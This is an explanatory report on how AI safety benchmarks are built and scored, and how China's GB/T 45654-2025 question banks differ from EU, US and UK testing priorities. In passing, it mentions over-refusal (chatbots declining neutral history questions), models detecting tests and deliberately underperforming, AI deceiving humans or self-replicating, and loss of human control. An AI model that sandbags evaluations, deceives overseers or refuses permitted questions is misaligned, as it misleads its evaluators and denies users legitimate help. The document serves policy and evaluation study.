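# What AI Safety Question Sets Measure, and How Their Priorities Differ Between Countries

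## How a safety question set is built and what its score means

A safety question set is a collection of prompts or tasks, fixed or regularly updated, with rules for scoring an AI model's responses. Testers use it to find out whether a model behaves in ways that its makers or a government consider unsafe. They give the model the questions, a grader marks each response, and the marks add up to a score, usually a percentage. Chinese official documents call such a collection a "question bank", while English-speaking researchers mostly say "benchmark" or "evaluation".

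*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and reports technical and social shortcomings across the field. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 released since 2018, 165 of them in English only, and reports that scores with the same name often rest on different graders and different definitions of success. A score such as "95% safe" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the answers were graded and what counted as success.

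The main bodies that set tests, or set rules for them, are these:

- In China, the national standard for generative AI services is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025); a technical committee, TC260, proposed it and administers it.
- In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluates models and writes voluntary guidance, such as the draft guide in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.
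- In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the government's testing body.
- The European Union sets requirements for model evaluations in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
- Nine countries and the EU, but not China, share methods in a network whose guide for outside testers is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026).
- AI companies and university groups write sets of their own.

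### From a list of harms to a pass mark

A safety question set starts from a risk taxonomy, the list of harms it should cover. AirBench 2024 takes its 314 risk categories from government regulations and company policies and spreads 5,694 prompts over them. It is one of five sets that *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) ran on small language models. The Chinese standard lists 31 risks, and the first is incitement to subvert state power. The choice of harms shows the setter's priorities most openly, because a harm missing from the list cannot lower a model's score. The number of questions per category also reflects those priorities, since it weights the score in a way few readers notice. In a plain average, a category with 50 questions counts two and a half times as much as one with 20.

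Whoever writes the prompts then has to decide where acceptable requests end. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 protein-design requests in groups of three. Within a group the task stays the same and only the target changes, for instance from a human receptor to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium to a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*. A refusal should therefore reflect the danger of the target rather than the wording of the request. Which targets count as most dangerous still depends on the list used to define that tier. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, who work at a company with an interest in AI for science, used the US government's list of select agents, together with the highest biosafety level and a toxin label from a protein database.

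The conditions of the test get less attention, but they can change the score a great deal. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without the maker's filters. A hosted service is the model plus whatever the company adds, such as standing instructions and filters on inputs and outputs. When Weidener and colleagues sent identical prompts to 19 models in May 2026, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. In that sample, which had only one European model, a model's provider predicted refusal but its country of origin did not. Anthropic's models refused far more often than the others, and 99.8% of their strict refusals carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a property of the service, not of the weights. On a subset of 36 prompts, changing the opening instruction also shifted refusal rates by 27 to 87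 percentage points in the three non-Anthropic models tested.

Testers can also switch safeguards off if the provider allows it or if they have the model's weights. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to record whether safeguards were on, explain why, and name the provider. The provider matters because the same model may have significantly different abilities when served by different providers.

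A person, a list of keywords, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model then grades the responses. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 sets for AI agents, which are systems that act through tools instead of only answering. Of these sets, 28 used fixed rules for scoring and only one used human markers with a rubric.

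Automatic graders make mistakes even when judging something as simple as whether the model refused. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used a small language model to spot refusals, then screened its verdicts and flagged 36.5% of 218,901 supposed refusals as probably not refusals. The grader typically missed answers that came inside a long hedge. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with 123 of 138 such flags. Like the questions, the grader's rules reflect the setter's priorities, and on political topics the rules may matter more than the questions. For example, the same neutral paragraph about a protest can pass under one set of rules and fail under another.

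The last choices are the metric and the pass mark. If the metric counts only unsafe responses, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Of the 40 agent sets in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 24 measure safety but not usefulness. To catch models that refuse too much, the Chinese standard includes a separate bank of questions that a model should not refuse. Its main pass mark is a "qualified rate" of 90%, which means that at least nine in ten sampled outputs must contain none of the 31 listed risks. Setting such a threshold requires a judgement about how much harm a failure would do. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for rude remarks but surely not for working instructions for making a nerve agent.

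### Four different things to measure

Some question sets test the content of a model's answers. The tester asks about topics such as history or ethnic groups, and the grader checks whether the reply contains anything on a list of risks. If the list covers content that an authority considers a threat to political or social order, the exercise can be described as an information-stability test, though this is not an official term. The Chinese standard's "generated content test question bank" covers much besides politics, including discrimination and trade secrets.

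Refusal behaviour is a separate matter because a model can handle a sensitive subject either by declining or by giving an answer the grader accepts. A safeguard test checks whether a model, as offered to users, declines or blocks harmful requests. It often involves red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best. Testers often run them with safeguards off, because a refusal would hide the ability they are looking for. They also try to improve the model's performance by rewording instructions or allowing more computing time. These adjustments can inflate the result, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to tune their prompts on one part of the question set and report results only on another part they have not looked at.

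None of these shows what a person could do with the model. An uplift test measures how much more harm someone could do with the model than with the means already available, such as web search. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for at least three arms: people working with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-only arm shows whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safer stand-in tasks. How well these predict performance on the real task is an open problem.

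Uplift tests also reflect their designers' priorities, although the results look like neutral measurements. The designers choose whether the person of concern is a novice or a trained biologist, which task stands in for the attack, and what the comparison group may use. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends basing the definition of uplift on an explicit risk model, which at least puts the choice in writing. Keeping AI out of the comparison group is difficult because search engines now have it built in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that some studies try to do so by restricting the group to online resources of the kind available in 2023. If the group gets help from AI by accident, the test understates how much the model being tested helps.

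Organizations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND, a US research institute, counts any gain in human performance as uplift, while UK AISI ties the term to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next, which could be measured without any human participants.

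### The arithmetic

Four formulas cover most of the scores:

- Refusal rate = prompts the model declines ÷ all prompts put to it
- Share of harmful requests answered = harmful prompts that receive the harmful content ÷ all harmful prompts put to it
- Uplift as a difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it
- Uplift as a ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

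On a set of purely harmful prompts, the share of replies that refuse and the share that help often add up to less than 100%, because some replies do neither. Shaik and colleagues count these separately as an ambiguity rate, which brings the total to 100%. On HarmBench, a common red-teaming set, a GPT-4o grader classed 55% of the replies from 16 small models as ambiguous. Each ambiguous reply usually gets half a point. When the researchers tried other defensible treatments (no points, a full point, leaving the reply out), a model's rank varied by more than seven places on average, even though the replies were the same. A second grader, from Meta's Llama family, gave the same mark as GPT-4o in 75% of cases, and most of the disagreement concerned ambiguous replies.

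A refusal rate also doesn't show whether a model refuses the right prompts. Weidener and colleagues calculated Youden's J, which subtracts the rate of mistaken refusals from the rate of warranted ones. The best model on that measure, xAI's Grok 4.20, ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Half of the 18 frontier models in the analysis also tended to hedge and then help with the most dangerous prompts, which a yes-or-no count of refusals does not capture.

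In a hypothetical experiment, researchers give 120 novices a laboratory task and randomly assign half of them to use a model. Of the 60 novices with the model, 12 succeed (20%), compared with 8 of the 60 without it (13.3%). The uplift is 6.7 percentage points as a difference, or 1.5 as a ratio.

Both numbers are correct, but they give different impressions. A rise from 2% to 3% is also a ratio of 1.5, but it means only one more person in a hundred succeeds. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio has a denominator of zero and becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating that case as a warning that the model has given people an ability they did not have at all. This seems a sensible rule for large groups, but in a small group a single lucky participant could trigger the warning.

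Chance could also explain the difference in the invented experiment. With 60 people in each group, the conventional 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +20 points, so the data are consistent with a substantial uplift or with none. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for reporting the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect with its interval, the comparison, and the period. A claim such as "The model increases success by 50%" leaves out almost all of this information.

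### Refusing without knowing

A model that declines all 200 questions about chemical weapons in a safeguard test has a refusal rate of 100% and gets full marks, whether or not it knows the chemistry. If its training never included the relevant chemistry, it would be useless to an attacker even without safeguards. If it knows the chemistry in detail, the risk depends heavily on how hard the refusals are to get around. A capability test with safeguards off can distinguish these two cases, and an uplift test can then show whether the knowledge is useful to a person. A model that answers all 200 questions but gets the chemistry wrong has a very low safeguard score, yet may give no uplift at all.

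Researchers have begun to treat "I don't know" and "I won't" as different behaviours. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models on both kinds of refusal in sequence. Models that learned safety refusals first declined harmful requests reliably but lost general ability and gave fewer correct answers. Models trained in the opposite order kept both their reliable refusals and their general ability. A model with a high refusal rate may therefore have become less capable, and some of its apparent caution may be incapacity. Shaik and colleagues saw a related effect among their small models, where ambiguous marks were concentrated among garbled or off-topic replies. On AirBench, the two smallest versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored as safer than the larger ones.

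### One Chinese word for safety and security

Translation complicates comparisons between countries because the Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for accidents and unforeseen problems and "security" for deliberate abuse or sabotage. The Chinese national standard's own English title uses the phrase "basic security requirements". Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "basic safety requirements" because they judged that the text deals mainly with unforeseen problems.

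That choice is defensible, but the distinction is not clear-cut, because the standard also requires providers to watch for injection attacks, look for backdoors in the model, and refuse questions that obviously try to induce illegal content, all of which concern deliberate abuse. The translation is also inconsistent. It puts the rule that providers must separate the training system from the live one under "Model Environment Security" in the main text and under "Model Environment Safety" in the assessment appendix.

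Most of the risks the document lists concern what generated text and images contain. English readers may instead expect tests for help with weapons if 安全 is translated as "safety", or rules against hackers if it is translated as "security". Translation into Chinese can also cause confusion. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and that change of emphasis is lost if the translator uses 安全 for both names. Counts of how often two governments write "safety" therefore reflect translators' choices as well as policy. Comparing the lists of risks, and the questions that testers write from them, is more reliable.

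## China's required question banks

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, lists risks and sets how many test questions each one requires, which shows its priorities more clearly than a list alone would. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Officials drafted it with companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, also took part.

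The standard specifies what kind of question bank each provider must build, how to sample from it and what mark to reach, but the provider writes all the questions. The standard is therefore good evidence of what the authorities want tests to cover, but much weaker evidence of the questions in any particular test.

### Which services the standard covers and how far it binds them

The standard mainly targets services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had already used this category in its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, according to the 2026 comparison of legal regimes in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Public-facing generative AI includes all typical chatbots and image generators, whether people use them through a chat window or a programming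 interface, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

The criterion selects services by their reach, regardless of the model's capabilities. It covers a weak chatbot that anyone can use but not a powerful model that a laboratory keeps for its own research, because the underlying rules exempt research. Fortune (2023) reported when the rules came out that they also exempt technology developed for use abroad.

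The legal duty comes from those rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued jointly in July 2023. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, summarize the two most relevant articles. Article 17 requires providers of opinion-shaping services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Under Article 4, they must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, is fair in commercial matters, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. The standard's five groups of risks follow this list almost item by item. Gaps in the standard may therefore come as much from the regulation's wording as from any later judgement about which dangers matter.

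Recommended Chinese national standards are marked GB/T, and mandatory ones GB. Of four national standards for generative AI that took effect in 2025, only the one on labelling AI-generated content is mandatory, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a compliance guide. Yet *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper that presents a safety test for AI agents, states that providers "must satisfy" GB/T 45654-2025. Both can be true because a company breaks no law merely by departing from a recommended standard, but it does need the regulator to accept its filing, the registration required before a public launch. The standard's introduction lists support for filing among its purposes, and a company that ignored the standard would have to persuade officials some other way.

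Much of the detail, including the list of risks and the instructions for building question banks, also sits in appendices marked "for reference", which offer guidance but impose no requirements. The main text gives the list of 31 risks more force, because the 90% qualified rate set there depends on it. The main text also requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to induce illegal and unhealthy content, and to answer everything else. The numerical thresholds for refusals, the sizes of the banks and the quotas for each risk appear only in the reference appendix, so a provider with 1,500 good questions could argue that it complies. The Georgetown translators of the standard doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter provisions, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

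### The weight on each risk

The bank for testing generated content must have at least 2,000 questions. The standard requires at least 50 on each risk in the groups on socialist core values and discrimination, and at least 20 on every other risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum per risk | Required places | Share of required places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 50 | 400 | 35% |
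| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | 40% |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 | 9% |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 | 12% |
| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | 20 | 40 | 4% |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 | 100% |

Seventeen risks need at least 50 questions each (850) and fourteen need at least 20 each (280), for a total of 1,130. Core values account for 35% of these questions, and core values and discrimination together account for 75%. The bank needs 2,000 questions, and the provider can divide the remaining 870 among the risks as it likes. Core values could therefore make up anywhere from 20% to 63.5% of a bank of exactly that size.

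Only some of the 400 core-values places are political. The first three risks in the group are incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system; harm to national security, interests or image; and separatism or the undermining of unity and stability. Together they account for 150 required places, or 13% of the total. The rest of the group covers terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits. Most governments would recognize much of that list. But "false and harmful information" and the final catch-all can be interpreted broadly, and a provider worried about the regulator could fill both with political questions.

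The rules require more questions on discrimination than on core values. The eight named grounds of discrimination are ethnicity, belief, nationality, region of origin, gender, age, occupation and health. Commercial violations include infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets. Violations of other people's rights include endangering someone's physical or mental health and using their likeness without permission. The last group concerns services in fields such as medicine, finance and critical infrastructure. Its two risks are content that grossly contradicts "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception" and content too unreliable to help the user.

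### Questions a model must refuse and questions it must answer

The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from the content bank at random and has people check the responses, then draws at least 1,000 for a check by technical means such as keywords and classifiers. At least 90% of the responses must pass each check. The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output before further processing, so the threshold applies to the model without the filters a company adds afterwards. Allowing one failure in ten therefore seems less lax than it would for a finished service. The thresholds for training data are stricter. At least 96% of a hand-checked sample of at least 4,000 items must be free of listed risks, as must at least 98% of a larger sample checked by technical means.

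A separate bank must contain at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, including at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the core-values and discrimination groups. The model must refuse 95% or more of a random sample of at least 300 of these questions. The bank does not need to cover the commercial, personal or service-related risks.

The must-answer bank also holds at least 500 questions, with at least 20 on each of 13 subjects. Nine of the subjects concern China:

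- its system
- its beliefs
- its image
- its culture
- its customs
- its ethnicity
- its geography
- its history
- its heroic martyrs, meaning people whom the state honours for dying in its service

The other four are gender, age, occupation and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of at least 300.

Companies are also supposed to keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, but a company that blocked every prompt containing a leader's name or a historical date would fail the must-answer test. That test counts only refusals. The content test covers whether an answer about a heroic martyr is acceptable, and its listed risks include harm to the national image. Together, the two tests give providers a reason to train in an approved answer on sensitive subjects, which takes more work than blocking prompts but satisfies both tests.

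In practice, chatbots seem to refuse more questions than the rules require. Read literally, the refusal rule requires a model to answer a neutral question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, since such a question is neither extreme nor an attempt to induce illegal content. But Euronews (2024) reported that the regulations had led China's most popular chatbots to decline questions on the subject. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026), which tested models with 2,303 questions, likewise attributes their high compliance to refusals of ambiguous or borderline prompts. Since the provider decides which bank a question belongs in, it can keep a subject it considers risky out of the must-answer bank and use safer questions about history instead.

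A specialized model, such as a chatbot built only for tax advice, need not discuss subjects like geography, but its provider must then add the subjects it leaves out to its must-refuse bank. The standard expects providers to update all the question banks at least monthly and the keyword library at least weekly, and to repeat their safety assessment after important changes to the model. Rates from March and June may therefore come from different questions, even for the same service.

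### What the samples can detect

Suppose a model's true qualified rate is 90%. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about ±1.9 percentage points. For a true refusal rate of 95% and a sample of 300, it is about ±2.5 points. These margins treat the questions as a random draw from a very large pool. If the provider draws 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, it has tested half the bank, so the margin for the model's score on the whole bank shrinks to about ±1.3 points. The ±1.9 figure is still the better guide to how the model would handle new questions of the same kind.

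The content test separates models fairly well. A model with a true rate of 88% would reach the mark in only about 3% of samples. The refusal tests separate models less reliably. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse would still reach 95% in about one sample in ten. The standard does not limit how many samples a provider may draw before reporting one.

Averaging causes a larger problem than chance. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only the minimum of 50 on subversion, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. It could fail every question on four such risks and still score about 90% if it answered the rest perfectly. The must-refuse test has the same weakness, because 20 questions on one risk in a bank of 500 become about 12 in a sample of 300, and the pass mark allows 15 failures. The formula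 counts every failure equally, but officials would not ignore a chatbot that called for the overthrow of the system 25 times out of 25. If the authorities care about particular failures, they need another check, and their own tests may provide it.

### No category for help with weapons or hacking

None of the 31 risks mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or assistance with cyberattacks. The standard's rules on injection attacks and backdoors protect the model itself and don't test whether it would help a user break into someone else's computer.

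A provider could include such questions, since a request for a nerve agent recipe might fall under national security, terrorism, endangering another person's health, or content that the law prohibits. But a bank with no such questions would still meet every quota. Even if a bank included them, the test would record only whether the output contained listed content. It would not measure whether the recipe worked or gave the user any uplift, so a wrong recipe and a correct one would each count as one failure in a thousand.

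### What changed between 2024 and 2025

An earlier text, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), published on 29 February 2024, did mention these dangers. It told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the misuse of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The passage came with no questions, samples or marks, but it was in the general provisions of a document that companies used when filing.

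In May 2024 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published a draft national standard under the same title, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Both the draft and the final version omit the passage on long-term risks, and neither gives a reason. TC260 may have thought the subject belonged in a separate document, and four months after the draft it published a general framework that covers such risks.

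| Provision | February 2024 (TC260-003) | May 2024 draft | Final standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 31 risks | Normative appendix | Appendix for reference | Appendix for reference |
| Qualified rate of 90% | Main text | Appendix for reference | Main text |
| Refusal marks of 95% and 5% | Main text | Appendix for reference | Appendix for reference |
| Passage on weapons, malware and self-replication | Yes | No | No |
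| Check on the supply chain for chips and software | Yes | Yes | No |

The bank sizes and quotas stayed the same in every version. The February document already recommended these numbers with "should" but required its pass marks with "shall". The May draft moved all the pass marks to the reference appendix, and the final version returned only the qualified rate to the main text. It thus gives more formal weight to whether the model's output is free of listed content than to anything else the tests measure.

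Other changes made the final text more thorough. It requires questions in every language the service supports, so a chatbot that also works in English cannot pass on Chinese questions alone. It adds rules for models that run on a user's device. The assessment appendix grew from a few pages into a long manual that gives, for nearly every requirement, a method, an expected result and a rule for deciding compliance. But the final text drops the duty in TC260-003 to build services only on foundation models that had gone through filing.

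### How filing works in practice

TC260-003 gives the clearest written account of what companies prepared. The company, or an agency it hired, went through the document clause by clause and recorded "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for the legal part all had to sign the report. A company that did not conform to a clause could still file if it explained why and set out a plan, or showed that another measure had the same effect.

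The application goes to the local branch of the CAC, which forwards it to the central office for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a digest of a press report. ChinaTalk reports that filing a generative model involves several rounds of direct testing by officials, while the older algorithm registration is relatively easy and largely a formality. It also warns that information on how the two systems differ is piecemeal.

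The most detailed account comes from a July 2024 *Financial Times* report, which other outlets repeated. According to NBC Chicago, local CAC officials asked each model questions, many of them about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, and also reviewed its training data and safety processes. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that its model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed the second after months of "guessing and adjusting".

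This account is weak evidence because it comes from one anonymous source at one company and predates the final standard. Still, the company had to guess, so it had evidently not received the questions with their marks. Companies can now buy help. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes agencies that work like test-preparation services and train chatbots to meet the censorship requirements. Their existence suggests that passing is difficult and that coaching helps. A pass alone does not show whether coaching changed how the model behaves or only fitted it to the expected questions and left it erratic on others.

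Both kinds of test emphasise content, but the official one appears to put more emphasis on politics. The standard's quotas allot more questions to discrimination than to any other category, whereas press accounts of the officials' questions focus on politics and the president. If those accounts are representative, the quotas understate how much political answers count towards approval.

### Catastrophic risks in Chinese policy

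China's leaders do discuss AI disasters, but mostly outside the filing rules. Zhang and colleagues trace the subject through official statements. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025, Xi called for systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. That same month, the two standards bodies issued a standard whose list of 31 risks includes none of the catastrophic ones.

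The fullest official treatment is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and CNCERT released in September 2025 under the guidance of the CAC. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in it. The framework warns that extremists and terrorists could acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through AI systems, and it proposes keeping sensitive data in these fields out of training. It recommends "circuit breakers" for extreme situations to address loss of human control. It also calls for an AI safety assessment system but does not set a test with a pass mark.

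Framework 2.0 is non-binding guidance. Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's voluntary risk framework but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulation much faster. TC260 moved quickly after the first version, setting out the standards needed to implement it within four months of its release. Several of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the autumn of 2025. Sheehan and Singer also think that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that this is unlikely to change. Although the framework has a bilingual edition, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* points out, they think its main audience is domestic, because the first version led to domestic standards and the CAC released the second during its own cybersecurity week.

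The drafts that TC260 put out for comment in 2026 touch on parts of this agenda:

- In April it consulted on ethical security guidelines for AI applications. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* lists the weakening of human control among the draft's five main risk categories. The guidelines could serve as a reference for authorities, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026).
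- On 15 July it released a draft national standard for classifying and grading the security of AI applications, as China Briefing reports. Framework 2.0 had proposed grading risks by a system's level of intelligence, its use and its scale.
- In August it closed a consultation on a practice guide for the security of interactions between AI agents, the subject of Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation*.

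These three texts are drafts, so they impose no duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) notes that Framework 2.0 lists agents among its risks but has not yet led to an instrument for them.

China's Cybersecurity Law is binding and mentions AI risk in general terms. China amended the law in October 2025, and Article 20 now directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and assessment, according to *Boiling the Frog*. The provision creates a legal basis for future rules, but it names no dangerous capability and sets no threshold that developers must test against.

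Companies have promised to go somewhat further. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that cover red-teaming and tests before release. The new China AI Safety and Development Association then became the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called its emergence a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and named the Shanghai AI conference that July as an early test of whether concrete commitments would follow. Some concrete commitments did follow when companies at a session the association convened there adopted a new version that promises stronger assessment of misuse "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues cautiously read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. They also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization,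 which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluations.

Technical work in China has gone beyond what the rules require. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework that sets "red lines" for biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specifies tests for some of them. In November 2025, the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on fifteen code-writing models and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often non-professionals could generate complete attack code, which is much closer to a question about uplift than anything in the national standard.

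Zhang and colleagues propose closing the gap by law. They want regulators to require evaluations of catastrophic risk and to make leading developers maintain frontier safety policies, which tie planned safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, also calls for dangerous-capability evaluations, along with red-teaming, before deployment wherever the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. The report states that it represents no country's position, but at least seven names on its list of contributors also appear among the drafters of GB/T 45654-2025, so the proposal is familiar to some of the people who write China's standards.

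The standard's 90% threshold measures the share of acceptable outputs, and a model can reach it however capable it is. Zhang and colleagues are therefore generous in taking the standard's numerical thresholds as an encouraging sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" safety standards. If TC260 added weapons as a 32nd risk and required 50 questions on it, a sample would contain about 25 of them, and a model could answer every one with working instructions and still pass. Testing for dangerous capabilities would require separate tasks with their own threshold, so that acceptable answers to other questions could not offset dangerous ones.

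## What the United States, the European Union, Britain and other governments ask to be tested

European law focuses first on the dangers that China's list of 31 risks leaves out. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, places its heaviest testing duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", models so capable that they could cause harm across the European market. The American and British governments worry about much the same dangers, but their testing bodies depend largely on companies' consent.

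### The European Union's four named risks

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming, which the Act calls adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattack.

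The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A weak chatbot with ten million users falls outside Article 55, although China's rules cover it because of its reach.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting the duty. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part and a statement by the independent experts who chaired the drafting. The chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. They also warned that hundreds of models may soon pass the computing threshold and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

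The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **CBRN:** a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
- **Cyber offence:** a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

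The entries on CBRN and cyber offence both mention "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. To measure this uplift, a developer has to find out what an attacker could already do and how much the model adds, which can't be done by checking whether a reply contains forbidden content.

Harmful manipulation comes closest to China's concern with public opinion, but the Code covers a model's power to persuade and deceive, whichever political side it serves. A single false sentence about a government could fail under the Chinese standard's risk of "false and harmful information", whereas under the Code it would matter only as evidence that the model could mislead people on a large scale.

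Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health and democratic processes, as well as hateful or false content. A risk on this list counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could have a significant impact on the European market. An insult that any small, free model could produce would probably not qualify. These conditions shift testing under the Code towards rare and severe harm, even though the examples overlap with much of China's list of 31 risks. Discrimination by a hiring tool, for example, falls mainly under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses.

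### How developers choose their tests

The Code does not specify how many questions developers must ask or what score a model must reach. Developers may use question-and-answer sets, practical tasks, red-teaming, simulations or studies of human uplift, as long as the methods suit the model and the risk. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to ask about.

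The Code is stricter about the quality of the tests. Testers must draw out as much of the model's capability as the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios could, for example by giving it tools, rewording prompts or training it further. They must also guard against the model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. Where needed, they get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. If the developer relies on safeguards to justify release, it must test those too, including against attempts to get around them.

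The results feed into a decision that works roughly as follows:

1. The developer describes how each risk could lead to harm.
2. It defines measurable "risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It adds a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail.
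5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

Suppose two companies test equally capable models on the same laboratory problems, and both models solve 70%. One company has set its tier for serious biological risk at 60%, so it must add safeguards before release. The other has set the tier at 80% and may release its model without them. Both companies could be following the Code if each justified its tier well. The Code requires developers to put that justification in a safety framework and give the framework unredacted to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In a separate report on the model, the developer must explain why its risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

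Outside evaluators check the developer's choices. They must be financially and operationally independent of the company, and the developer must give them adequate access, time and computing power. The developer can do without them if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified. After release, the developer must also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

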